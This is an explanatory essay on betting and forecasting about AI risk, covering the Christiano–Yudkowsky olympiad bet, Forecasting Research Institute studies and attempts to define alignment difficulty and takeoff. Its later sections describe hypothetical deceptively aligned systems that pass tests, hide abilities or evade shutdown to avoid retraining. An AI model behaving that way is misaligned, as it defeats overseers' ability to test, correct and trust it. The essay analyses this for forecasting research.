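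In February 2022 Christiano set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and the stake was credit as a forecaster. Yudkowsky had rejected the Grand Challenge's condition that developers release the AI as open source before the contest, because it had nothing to do with what AI could do. Christiano didn't care about the condition either.

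The question easily passed the filters described earlier, for reasons that have little to do with takeoff. It had ready-made rules, expert graders and a deadline less than four years away, and the two men gave different odds.

### What a win was worth

Christiano measured the credit in bits, by comparing the probabilities each man had given to whatever then happened. Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance to an AI winning gold, and Christiano 8%. If an AI won, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, and Yudkowsky would get 1 bit, since one bit is a factor of two. If no AI won, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.095, and Christiano would get log₂ 1.095, or about 0.13 bits.

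The lopsided rewards were fair because Yudkowsky was unlikely to win. By their own estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and Christiano about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1).

These are small amounts. An observer who started by trusting both men equally and followed the arithmetic strictly would need to see Yudkowsky win four such bets before trusting him ten times as much as Christiano. Christiano would need 26 wins for the same advantage. The bet would have been more informative if Christiano had kept his first estimate of 4%, which he improved by looking at past contests. Against Yudkowsky's 16%, a gold medal would then have been worth 2 bits.

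One reader thought even a doubling of trust was far too much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied the subject closely. Christiano largely agreed with the reader, and moved the passage about doubling into a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours' thinking by each of them, when the real interest was in whose model of AI was right.

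The bet also did little to test Yudkowsky's theory in particular. Another reader took his side for different reasons and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of a gold medal above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual view. If many people who expect a smooth takeoff would also have taken Yudkowsky's side, a gold medal is only weak evidence against a smooth takeoff.

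### What Christiano said the result would show

Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude, which few bettors do. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold might also raise his probability of a hard, or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the pace of progress depends on social facts and engineering effort rather than on smooth, gradual improvement. It would also be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow. A silver or bronze would not change any of these views.

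These figures also imply what Christiano should have concluded if no AI had won gold. He gave gold an 8% chance, so his 30% has to be a weighted average of 50% with a gold and about 28% without one (0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28.3 ≈ 30), a gap of 22 points. In the earlier example, the result of Ana and Ben's bet on a company's release date could change either one's estimate by only 2 points. By Christiano's figures, the olympiad was therefore close to being a crux for him, though he was fairly sure no AI would win gold.

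In the same post, Christiano said the bet mostly just tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It also wouldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving. Nor would it test whether trends are a good guide, because there was hardly a trend to extend. He believed that many other questions did bear on these matters, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on.

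These two assessments are somewhat at odds, because Christiano expected to change his conclusion a lot in response to a result that would test few of his reasons for it.

### July 2025

In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in a formal language, and a companion geometry program together solved four of the six problems. That earned a silver-medal score, which did not count under Christiano's terms. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Google DeepMind soon announced that a version of its Gemini model had also solved five, and the olympiad's own coordinators had marked its work.

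People then had to decide whether this met the terms. Traders on Manifold had earlier asked whether the AI needed to write its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and one reported that Christiano would concede either way. Both winning models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI had also arranged its own marking by three former medallists. One reader of Christiano's post thought that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another pointed to Yudkowsky's 2021 wording, which required only that the capability exist by the end of 2025.

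The Manifold market rose from about 40% before the news to 93% and later resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. His willingness to concede did more to settle the bet than the written terms, which did not specify the format or the marking.

His other forecast did better. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem six, which almost no human contestant managed. Epoch AI describes the proof as a long, tedious analysis of cases that no human would want to read. But his rule counted problem three as the hardest that year, because it was combinatorics and problem six was algebra, and AlphaProof failed problem three. In 2025 problem six was the hardest, and neither company's model solved it.

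Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction but somewhat less. By that rule, the olympiad result alone should have put the probability he gave to a hard takeoff between 30% and 50%.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" because the threshold for gold depends on how the human contestants do, and humans and machines find different problems hard. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result, but nearly all of that came from scenarios in which the system ground through convenient problems and showed nothing new. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem three or six. Language models then won gold and solved problem three, though it was unusually easy that year.

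The bet didn't distinguish between a specialised theorem-prover and a general language model, although the difference affects what the result means for takeoff. Christiano had expected to learn little about crowded fields because theorem-proving was neglected. But the winning models came from two of the best-funded labs in the world, and OpenAI credited its result to general-purpose training methods. He couldn't allow for this in his advance statement because in 2022 he didn't know how an AI would win.

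The result also fits both men's accounts. Someone who agrees with Christiano could call the progress smooth, with a silver medal one year and a gold the next as investment rose. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could reply that in 2021 he described much the same sequence of shocking headlines followed by a win a year later, and that his prediction was only a year early.

### What the search cost and what it produced

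This is a strong example for critics of the betting norm. Yudkowsky and Christiano were both well informed, wanted to bet about takeoff, and spent a good deal of time trying. They ended up betting on a school mathematics contest, and the one who proposed the terms said beforehand that it would test few of their disagreements.

The search for a bet may also have crowded out other discussion. One reader of the September conversation complained that Christiano had made almost no arguments, because once he joined, the two men described their beliefs in order to find a bet instead of giving reasons for them. Christiano wasn't sure that betting was a good use of time. Yudkowsky thought they were trying to bet too early, and wanted to ask first which events would feel more like living in one man's world than in the other's. But the reader's complaint is overstated, because while looking for a bet,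 the two men argued at length about regulation, investment and whether new inventions have profitable predecessors, all of which bear on takeoff.

They also learned things from the search that they could have used without a bet. Christiano said his main update from the first conversation was that Yudkowsky thought somebody might come out of nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but not with one that earned a fortune, because regulation and general sluggishness would limit its earnings. This helps to explain why they found it so hard to bet on revenue. While discussing transformers, they found that they also disagreed about how much of AI's progress comes from unpredictable ideas by small groups and how much from spending more on what already works. Christiano and colleagues record that Christiano thought this was the relevant question for forecasting the final stage of AI development.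 It is much closer to the dispute about takeoff than the olympiad is, and they reached it by asking what would surprise each of them.

The finished bet was most useful for Christiano's original purpose, which was to put predictions on record so that others could check them. He was tired of hearing that people with his views kept being surprised by events. The record now shows that the gold medal was a clear surprise for him, though a mild one, since anyone who gives 8% to a dozen separate events should expect about one of them to happen. Without the written forecasts, either man could have said afterwards that he had expected a gold medal all along.

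The bet was much less useful for understanding the original dispute. When the result came in, one reader of Christiano's post admitted losing track of which underlying models of AI had led to the disagreement.

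## How much do near-term AI questions tell us about catastrophe?

Christiano wrote down in advance how far an olympiad gold medal would move his other forecasts. In two projects published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock works with, similarly asked small groups of people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and how their answer would change if particular events happened before then.

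The results are directly relevant to the streetlight critique. If learning the answers to the questions people like to bet on would barely change anyone's mind about catastrophe, then a debate focused on those questions neglects what is in dispute.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The value of information was measured above as the gap between a person's credence in a claim *C* if an event *E* happens and their credence if it doesn't. This measure ignores how likely *E* is. In one of the FRI projects, the typical sceptic gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, which would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. But the typical sceptic gave such a pair of disasters only a 0.25% chance, and so expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

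FRI's measure therefore weights each change of mind by its probability. Suppose a person's credence moves from *p* to *q*. The size of the move, in bits, is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the credence stays where it was and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. The value of information is the average move over the two possible answers:

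VOI = *P*(*E*) × *D*(*P*(*C* given *E*), *P*(*C*)) + *P*(not *E*) × *D*(*P*(*C* given not *E*), *P*(*C*))

The most informative source possible would be an oracle that reveals whether *C* will happen. For someone whose credence in *C* is *p*, the oracle is worth −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This quantity, called entropy, measures how uncertain the person is to begin with. FRI reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum.

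*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of someone who thinks a catastrophe is 25% likely and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their credence to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. By the formula, a "yes" is worth 0.178 bits and a "no" 0.008 bits, so the question is worth 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.042 bits. That is about 5% of the 0.811 bits the oracle would provide.

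That figure understates how informative the question is. In percentage points, this person expects the question to change their probability by 7.5 points on average, compared with 37.5 for the oracle, so on that scale the question is a fifth as informative. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because many of their participants gave very low probabilities, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

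To Ana, the benchmark question that she and Ben couldn't bet on is worth 13% of the maximum, while the release-date question they did bet on is worth 0.15%.

### Popular questions and purpose-built ones

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions worth predicting, whereas most forecasting research studies who predicts well and how to combine their predictions. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

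Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The interviewee then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot. Anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions would receive $1,000.

A separate team, rather than the experts, wrote the resolution criteria and ended up with 75 questions. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives through some administrative system. The team turned this into a list of thresholds for 2030, any one of which would count as the warning shot. One threshold is met if AI systems cut at least 1% of a country's people off from their money for a year, and another if they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens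 from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, spending about a minute on each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also judged ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. On average, they put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25%. The table shows some of their scores.

| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
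|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts see no reduction in the risk afterwards | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
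| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI can answer questions about a novel | Platforms | 0.05% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A language model plays chess well | Platforms | 0.00% |

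Nine of the 13 interview questions on the shorter list were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). A difference this large would turn up about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance.

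The Turing test bet was the second most informative of the popular questions. The superforecasters thought the result was uncertain, giving the computer a 43% chance of passing, but they didn't expect to learn much about extinction from it. Eleven experts who took a shorter version of the survey scored the bet even lower, at 0.15%, though they put the risk of extinction at 17% on average. If anything, a pass would have made these experts slightly less worried.

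The experts' questions also covered a different mix of topics from those on forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues labeled the experts' questions and 265 platform questions by topic, allowing more than one label per question. Alignment accounted for 20% of the labels in the experts' set and 12% on the platforms. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% in the experts' set and 7% on the platforms. Capabilities and investment were more common on the platforms, with 48% of the labels compared with 36% in the experts' set.

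This is the best available evidence that popular questions lean towards what is easy to measure and away from what experts think matters. But AI capabilities and investment were also the largest topic in the experts' own set, even though the experts had an hour to name the best warning signs of extinction and did not have to make them measurable.

### How far to trust the ninefold difference

Both numbers in the ratio are small, since the interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum and the popular ones about 0.12%. Even questions that experts designed for the purpose gave these superforecasters very little information about extinction.

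A few people also had a large effect on the scores. One superforecaster gave the administrative lockout only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the lockout happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Three of those seven would not have changed their estimate of extinction, and one would have lowered it. Without the unusual answer, the interview questions for 2030 would average about 0.8%, still more than six times the figure for the popular ones. The ranking within the table is much less certain, and McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the interview questions.

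The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most of them reached the final survey by doing well in the quick first round, while the researchers picked the popular questions by how many people had engaged with them. If someone had screened all 265 platform questions for informativeness, the best ten would probably have done better than the ten most popular. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that people on these platforms choose questions that interest them for their own sake, and that nobody there was trying to find warning signs of extinction. So we can learn from the result what people forecast when left to themselves, but not what two opponents would come up with if they sat down to find a bet about catastrophe.

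The superforecasters' estimates were also unstable. Seven of the eight took another survey in early 2024, about seven months after the main one. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 1% to 4.2%, which was enough to raise the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. The change may have come from news about AI or from thinking through the scenarios in the survey. Either way, it was larger than most individual questions would have produced.

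Some of the best questions scored well because they are about events close to catastrophe. If AI had killed a million people and the world had failed to reduce the danger, much of what the sceptics doubt would already have happened. The superforecasters would raise their estimates 23-fold on average if this occurred, but they gave it a 6% chance, and it has until 2050 to happen. The question is little use to a bettor who wants an answer within a few years.

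On the other hand, all of these questions were resolvable, and they weren't limited to benchmark scores. The team wrote rules for settling questions about power-seeking, deception and political exclusion, which counts against the idea that resolvable questions are bound to be trivial. The revenue question also did well, even though company revenue is among the easiest things to check.

McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews, a team of writers and a panel of forecasters to produce their questions, and they recommend the full process only for important topics with generous funding. Several of the questions also need a panel of experts to decide the answer. The researchers posted some of the best ones on Metaculus and Manifold, but suspected that such complicated questions would be less fun to forecast and would attract fewer people. If they are right, forecasters will tend to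 choose less informative questions even when better ones are available for free.

For the experts, questions about later decades were much more informative. They averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for questions that resolve by 2030. This gap remained when the researchers removed any single question or person. The experts' most informative question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. A popular Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 scored 4.2% for the experts but 0.14% for the superforecasters. A capability milestone can therefore be informative to people who already believe that capable AI is dangerous. But the milestones that were informative to the experts were far more demanding than a chess game or a Turing test, and much further off.

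### Eight weeks of looking for a crux

*Conditional Trees* measured what individuals would learn, while the other project tried to find questions that would bring two opposed camps closer together. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The catastrophe in question was human extinction, or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years.

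The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and the sceptics spent a median of 80. Both groups read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. By the end they could do this well, so the researchers doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the dispute.

Hardly anyone was persuaded. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. A version of this research, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

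The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into questions that people forecast in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that people studied for about an hour. Nearly all the questions had to resolve by 2030.

Questions on many popular topics were not very informative. The answers to six questions would not have changed the views of the median member of either camp. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year up to 2030. Participants thought this had little to do with AI risk or wouldn't be very surprising anyway. Another was whether AI would write both published review articles and bestselling apps by itself. The question of whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug was worth 0.48% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic.

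Rosenberg and colleagues also published each camp's odds, so we can check whether looking for a good bet leads people to a crux. The camps disagreed most about whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release, with a median of 80% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. If a member of each camp with those odds traded a ticket at $45 that paid $100 if testing was required, each would expect to gain $35, which makes this easily the best bet in the set. Yet it was one of the six questions whose answers would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

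The next widest gap, 65% against 14%, was over whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals". These are aims, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any other goal. That question was also among the six.

On one question, the camps agreed on the forecast but disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Because both camps thought a solution equally likely, they had no reason to bet on whether it would arrive.

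So in these 22 people's forecasts, searching for the largest difference in odds would have led away from the dispute, as the earlier example of Ana and Ben suggested might happen. But large differences can also occur on questions that are central to the dispute. The camps' odds were well apart on the question that turned out to be the best shared crux, too.

### What each camp wanted to know

Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the group's median member, it had 2.43% of the maximum possible information value. The sceptics' question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

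These questions work well for a bet because anyone can ask the people concerned. But they track expert opinion rather than AI behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence had emerged. If so, a bettor would learn that such evidence existed, but not what it was.

The rest of the lists had little in common. The concerned group cared about alignment, evidence of misaligned capabilities and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics cared about whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, and whether AI would interfere in an election or have to be shut down for seeking power. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill every human in a short time, so it makes sense that lethal technology ranked high on their list. Progress on one group's questions would often not change the other group's views.

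Answering some questions would even widen the disagreement between the two groups. If the five alignment researchers didn't change their minds, the concerned group would worry more and the sceptics' views would stay the same. Since most people expected that outcome, the median pair could expect to disagree about 10% more once the question was resolved.

The participants' best individual questions were more informative than these group figures suggest. For half of the concerned group, the best question was worth at least 5.3% of the maximum, the basis of the worked example above. For half of the sceptics, it was worth at least 9.5%. The true figures are probably lower, because these are each person's highest score from more than 30 rapid forecasts, and some of those scores will be high by mistake.

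### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. The evidence has to come from the real world or a close simulation of it. For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this question, in its longer or shorter version, was the one that would most reduce their disagreement. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

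To measure this, Rosenberg and colleagues used the "value of discrimination", the amount by which two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a question. Their example is the pair in the middle of the ranking for this question, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, so they began 22.7 percentage points apart.

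| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it. To combine the two cases, the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of about 22% for a "yes". On their logarithmic scale, the pair's expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%, which they translate as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps in the table with the same weights gives 21.7, so in plain percentage points the best shared crux would narrow the gap by about one point.

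The most likely way for the two sides to converge is that 2030 ends without a dramatic discovery and the concerned side becomes a little less worried. Even then, Yael would still think a catastrophe about a hundred times as likely as Blake does. The question could resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" before the deadline, so anyone who bets on it to reach agreement will probably have to wait until the end of 2030.

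Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. One concerned participant would have been somewhat relieved, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous behaviour in time. Another thought that it would shorten the time left but also make a proper response from governments more likely, and didn't know how the two effects balanced. A sceptic, James, objected that a model might have the capabilities "only barely", and that a "yes" would lead people to work harder on safeguards. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found some of the terms confusing, and thought that on one interpretation, a model built for specialised hardware would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers, which is much harder than the other conditions.

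The two sides may still interpret the answer differently after a question resolves. Someone who expects dangerous AI will picture an alarming "yes", such as a model that resists a powerful government, while someone who doesn't will picture a "yes" that barely meets the wording. Their forecasts on the same question are then about different events.

A reader raised a similar doubt about *Conditional Trees*, in which experts would nearly have doubled their estimates of extinction after the administrative lockout. The reader asked why, since a frightening incident might make leaders take the risk seriously and so reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each question, and that these experts might not have expected this type of incident to provoke much response. It added that the concerned participants in the other project would have become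 less worried after a pair of escalating disasters.

That was true of the forecasts they had spent an hour on, where such disasters lowered their median estimate from 25% to 17%. In their quick forecasts on the same theme, the disasters had raised the median, to 37%. If people can't reliably say whether an event would raise or lower their estimate, small differences between questions on these scales mean very little. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data to see how far the rankings depended on who happened to take part, and found that most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

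### Why one question rarely closes a large gap

The poor results may reflect a failure to think of better questions, and the researchers invite readers to try. But there is also a mathematical limit on how much we can expect to learn from any question.

As with Christiano's figures, a person's credence today has to be a weighted average of the credences they might hold after learning an answer, so a confident sceptic must expect to remain a sceptic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their credence to 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to 20%.

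The gap will usually close, then, only if the concerned person lowers her estimate. For a "no" to take her from 25% to nearly zero, she must believe that a catastrophe by 2100 is almost impossible unless the event happens first, and she must give the event at least a 25% chance. Few events before 2030 meet both conditions, because AI could go wrong in many ways in the seven decades that follow. For example, more than half of Yael's 22.9% (0.685 × 19.4, or 13.3 points) comes from futures in which the evaluators reach no such conclusion by 2030.

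A near-term question can still be decisive. Rosenberg and colleagues construct a case in which Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the explosion has happened, nearly all of their disagreement about extinction will disappear.

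Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything except one forecast of economic growth over a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that large disagreements are unlikely to be like this, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. This is a reasonable presumption, though not a proof. There is plenty of evidence to discuss about such a forecast, so two people who had argued for weeks would probably have found it and made some progress on it. The disagreements that remain tend to be spread over many questions, or to concern what the answers would mean.

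Several answers together could shift forecasts more than any single one. In the early 2024 survey for *Conditional Trees*, seven superforecasters considered every combination of four questions: the administrative lockout, the million deaths, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and whether experts thought that extinction-level pathogens would become feasible and cheap. They would multiply their estimate of extinction by 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%, if all four answers were yes, and cut it to about a third of its original value if all four were no. This suggests that opponents would do better to agree on a portfolio of questions than to look for a perfect one, much as Robinson and colleagues recommend for consciousness research. The other project didn't cover combinations, so we can't tell from it how far a portfolio would have brought the two camps together.

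Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a kind of bet that avoids part of the problem, in which one camp bets that the other will be more surprised than it expects to be. The concerned group thought many warning signs were much more likely than the sceptics did, so it expected the sceptics to learn more than they expected to. By the concerned group's odds, the question about autonomous capabilities would be roughly 120 times as informative to the median sceptic as it was by the sceptics' own odds. A bet by the concerned group would be about how far the sceptics' estimates change, which is closer to the dispute than a bet on the event alone.

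### What lies beyond 2030

The two camps agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

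The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about timing and about how the danger would unfold. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. No benchmark result due next spring would settle these disagreements, so a debate limited to such results would leave them out.

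Near-term questions might still help indirectly, by showing whose view of AI leads to better predictions. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and the researchers plan to see which camp did better. There is an early result from the 2022 tournament that preceded the project, where superforecasters expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. An AI did so in 2025, so the experts were closer, though both groups expected it too late.

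It isn't clear how much this should increase trust in the experts' forecasts about extinction. Someone can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about its consequences. In that tournament, the two groups often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. The researchers leave open how much a good record of forecasting AI in 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. They also note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within about two years.

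## Can alignment difficulty, takeoff and catastrophe be put into resolvable terms?

Most of the questions in the two FRI projects were stand-ins for the larger disputes over alignment, takeoff and catastrophe. People have also tried to write questions about each dispute directly, but every version so far leaves out something that the two sides care about.

### Alignment difficulty

The most careful attempt to put alignment difficulty into resolvable terms is McCaslin and colleagues' question on whether the world will still have no aligned AGI by 2070. Their experts found it among the most informative questions. It resolves "yes" unless a single AI system meets four conditions.

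Two of the conditions are about ability. The system must average 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The other two are about alignment. The system must do well on the best alignment tests of the day, as chosen by a panel of experts. In a survey of leading AI safety researchers, the median respondent must also be at least 75% confident that the system is "truly rather than deceptively aligned", and fewer than 10% can be less than 50% confident.

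The ability conditions reflect what was hard when the team wrote them. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 43.9% on the exams, and in 2022 the programming system AlphaCode solved about 10% of the problems with five attempts at each. A system could meet both conditions and still be far weaker than the superhuman AI that worries people most. The answer could therefore be "no" because researchers had aligned a fairly modest system, even if they could not align a much more capable one. It could also be "yes" for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a government ban on AGI.

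A deeper problem with the alignment tests is that aligned and deceptively aligned systems both pass them. A deceptively aligned system has goals its developers didn't intend, but behaves well under testing because it has worked out that they would otherwise retrain it or shut it down.

Suppose a researcher thinks a new system is 50% likely to be aligned, 25% likely to be openly misaligned and 25% likely to be deceptive. An aligned or deceptive system would pass the tests 95% of the time, and an openly misaligned one would pass 10% of the time. If the system passes, the researcher should now think it 64% likely to be aligned, 32% likely to be deceptive and 3% likely to be openly misaligned. The result nearly rules out open misalignment, but an aligned system is still twice as likely as a deceptive one, as it was before the test. More tests of the same kind would never raise the researcher's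 confidence in alignment above 67%, which is short of the 75% that the survey requires.

A test can separate aligned systems from deceptive ones only if the deceptive ones fail it more often, perhaps because they don't realise they are being tested or because researchers can examine their internal workings. If deceptive systems failed a well-disguised test half the time, a pass would raise the researcher's confidence that a system is aligned from 64% to about 80%. But this calculation requires knowing how often deceptive systems fail. Researchers could train some systems to be deceptive and count how often they fail, though these might behave differently from systems that became deceptive by accident.

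McCaslin and colleagues' survey condition covers this gap by letting researchers weigh whatever other evidence they have, but the bet then depends on expert opinion. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that experts' answers change substantially with the framing of a question and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. It also reports that between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The term roughly means AI that does every task better than people. Some of that change was probably a sensible response to new AI models, but it shows how much the outcome of a bet could depend on the year of the survey.

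Another question in the same set would count alignment as difficult if the leaders of well-funded alignment organisations, surveyed in 2070, gave a median estimate above 10% for the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100. (It would also count as difficult if a panel judged that someone had proved a central part of the problem computationally intractable.) But the risk also depends on how developers and governments behave. Careless developers might not bother with alignment even if it is easy, and governments might stop anyone from building dangerous systems if it is hard. People who think alignment is easy are also unlikely to be leading alignment organisations.

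A better version would ask the heads of safety at four AI organisations in 2030 how likely high-level machine intelligence would be to cause extinction within 20 years if someone trained it that day with existing techniques. Alignment would count as difficult if the median answer was above 50%. This comes closer to the technical problem because it leaves aside what governments and developers will do in the meantime. However, three of the four organisations are companies that sell AI.

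All of these versions fail in an important case, when a deceptive system fools the experts. Someone who expects this would also expect the experts to call the system aligned, and could lose the bet despite being right about alignment.

### Takeoff and world output

Takeoff looks easier to put into resolvable terms, because statisticians already measure economic growth. By Christiano's 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows about 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano is predicting a period of growth far faster than today's before output first doubles within a single year.

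*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why takeoff speed matters. In a slow takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is happening, and there is time to test weaker systems and bring in governments. In a fast one, researchers have to prepare their alignment methods in advance, without trial and error.

The definition has no deadline, so bettors would have to add one. It can also classify steady technical progress as a fast takeoff, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect the total until late. For example, suppose the world economy consists of 100 units that grow by 3% a year, plus 0.1 units that depend on AI and grow fivefold every year. After four years the total has risen from 100.1 to 175, which is less than double. In the fifth year it more than doubles, to 428, so the takeoff is fast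 by Christiano's definition even though AI has grown at the same rate throughout.

Regulation could have a similar effect by keeping useful AI off the market until something more powerful arrives. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off on discovering them, and growth would then look disappointing until the AI no longer needed to hide. The possibility of such deception makes growth figures hard to interpret, just as it makes alignment tests hard to trust.

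Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that what we care about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI progress would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time.

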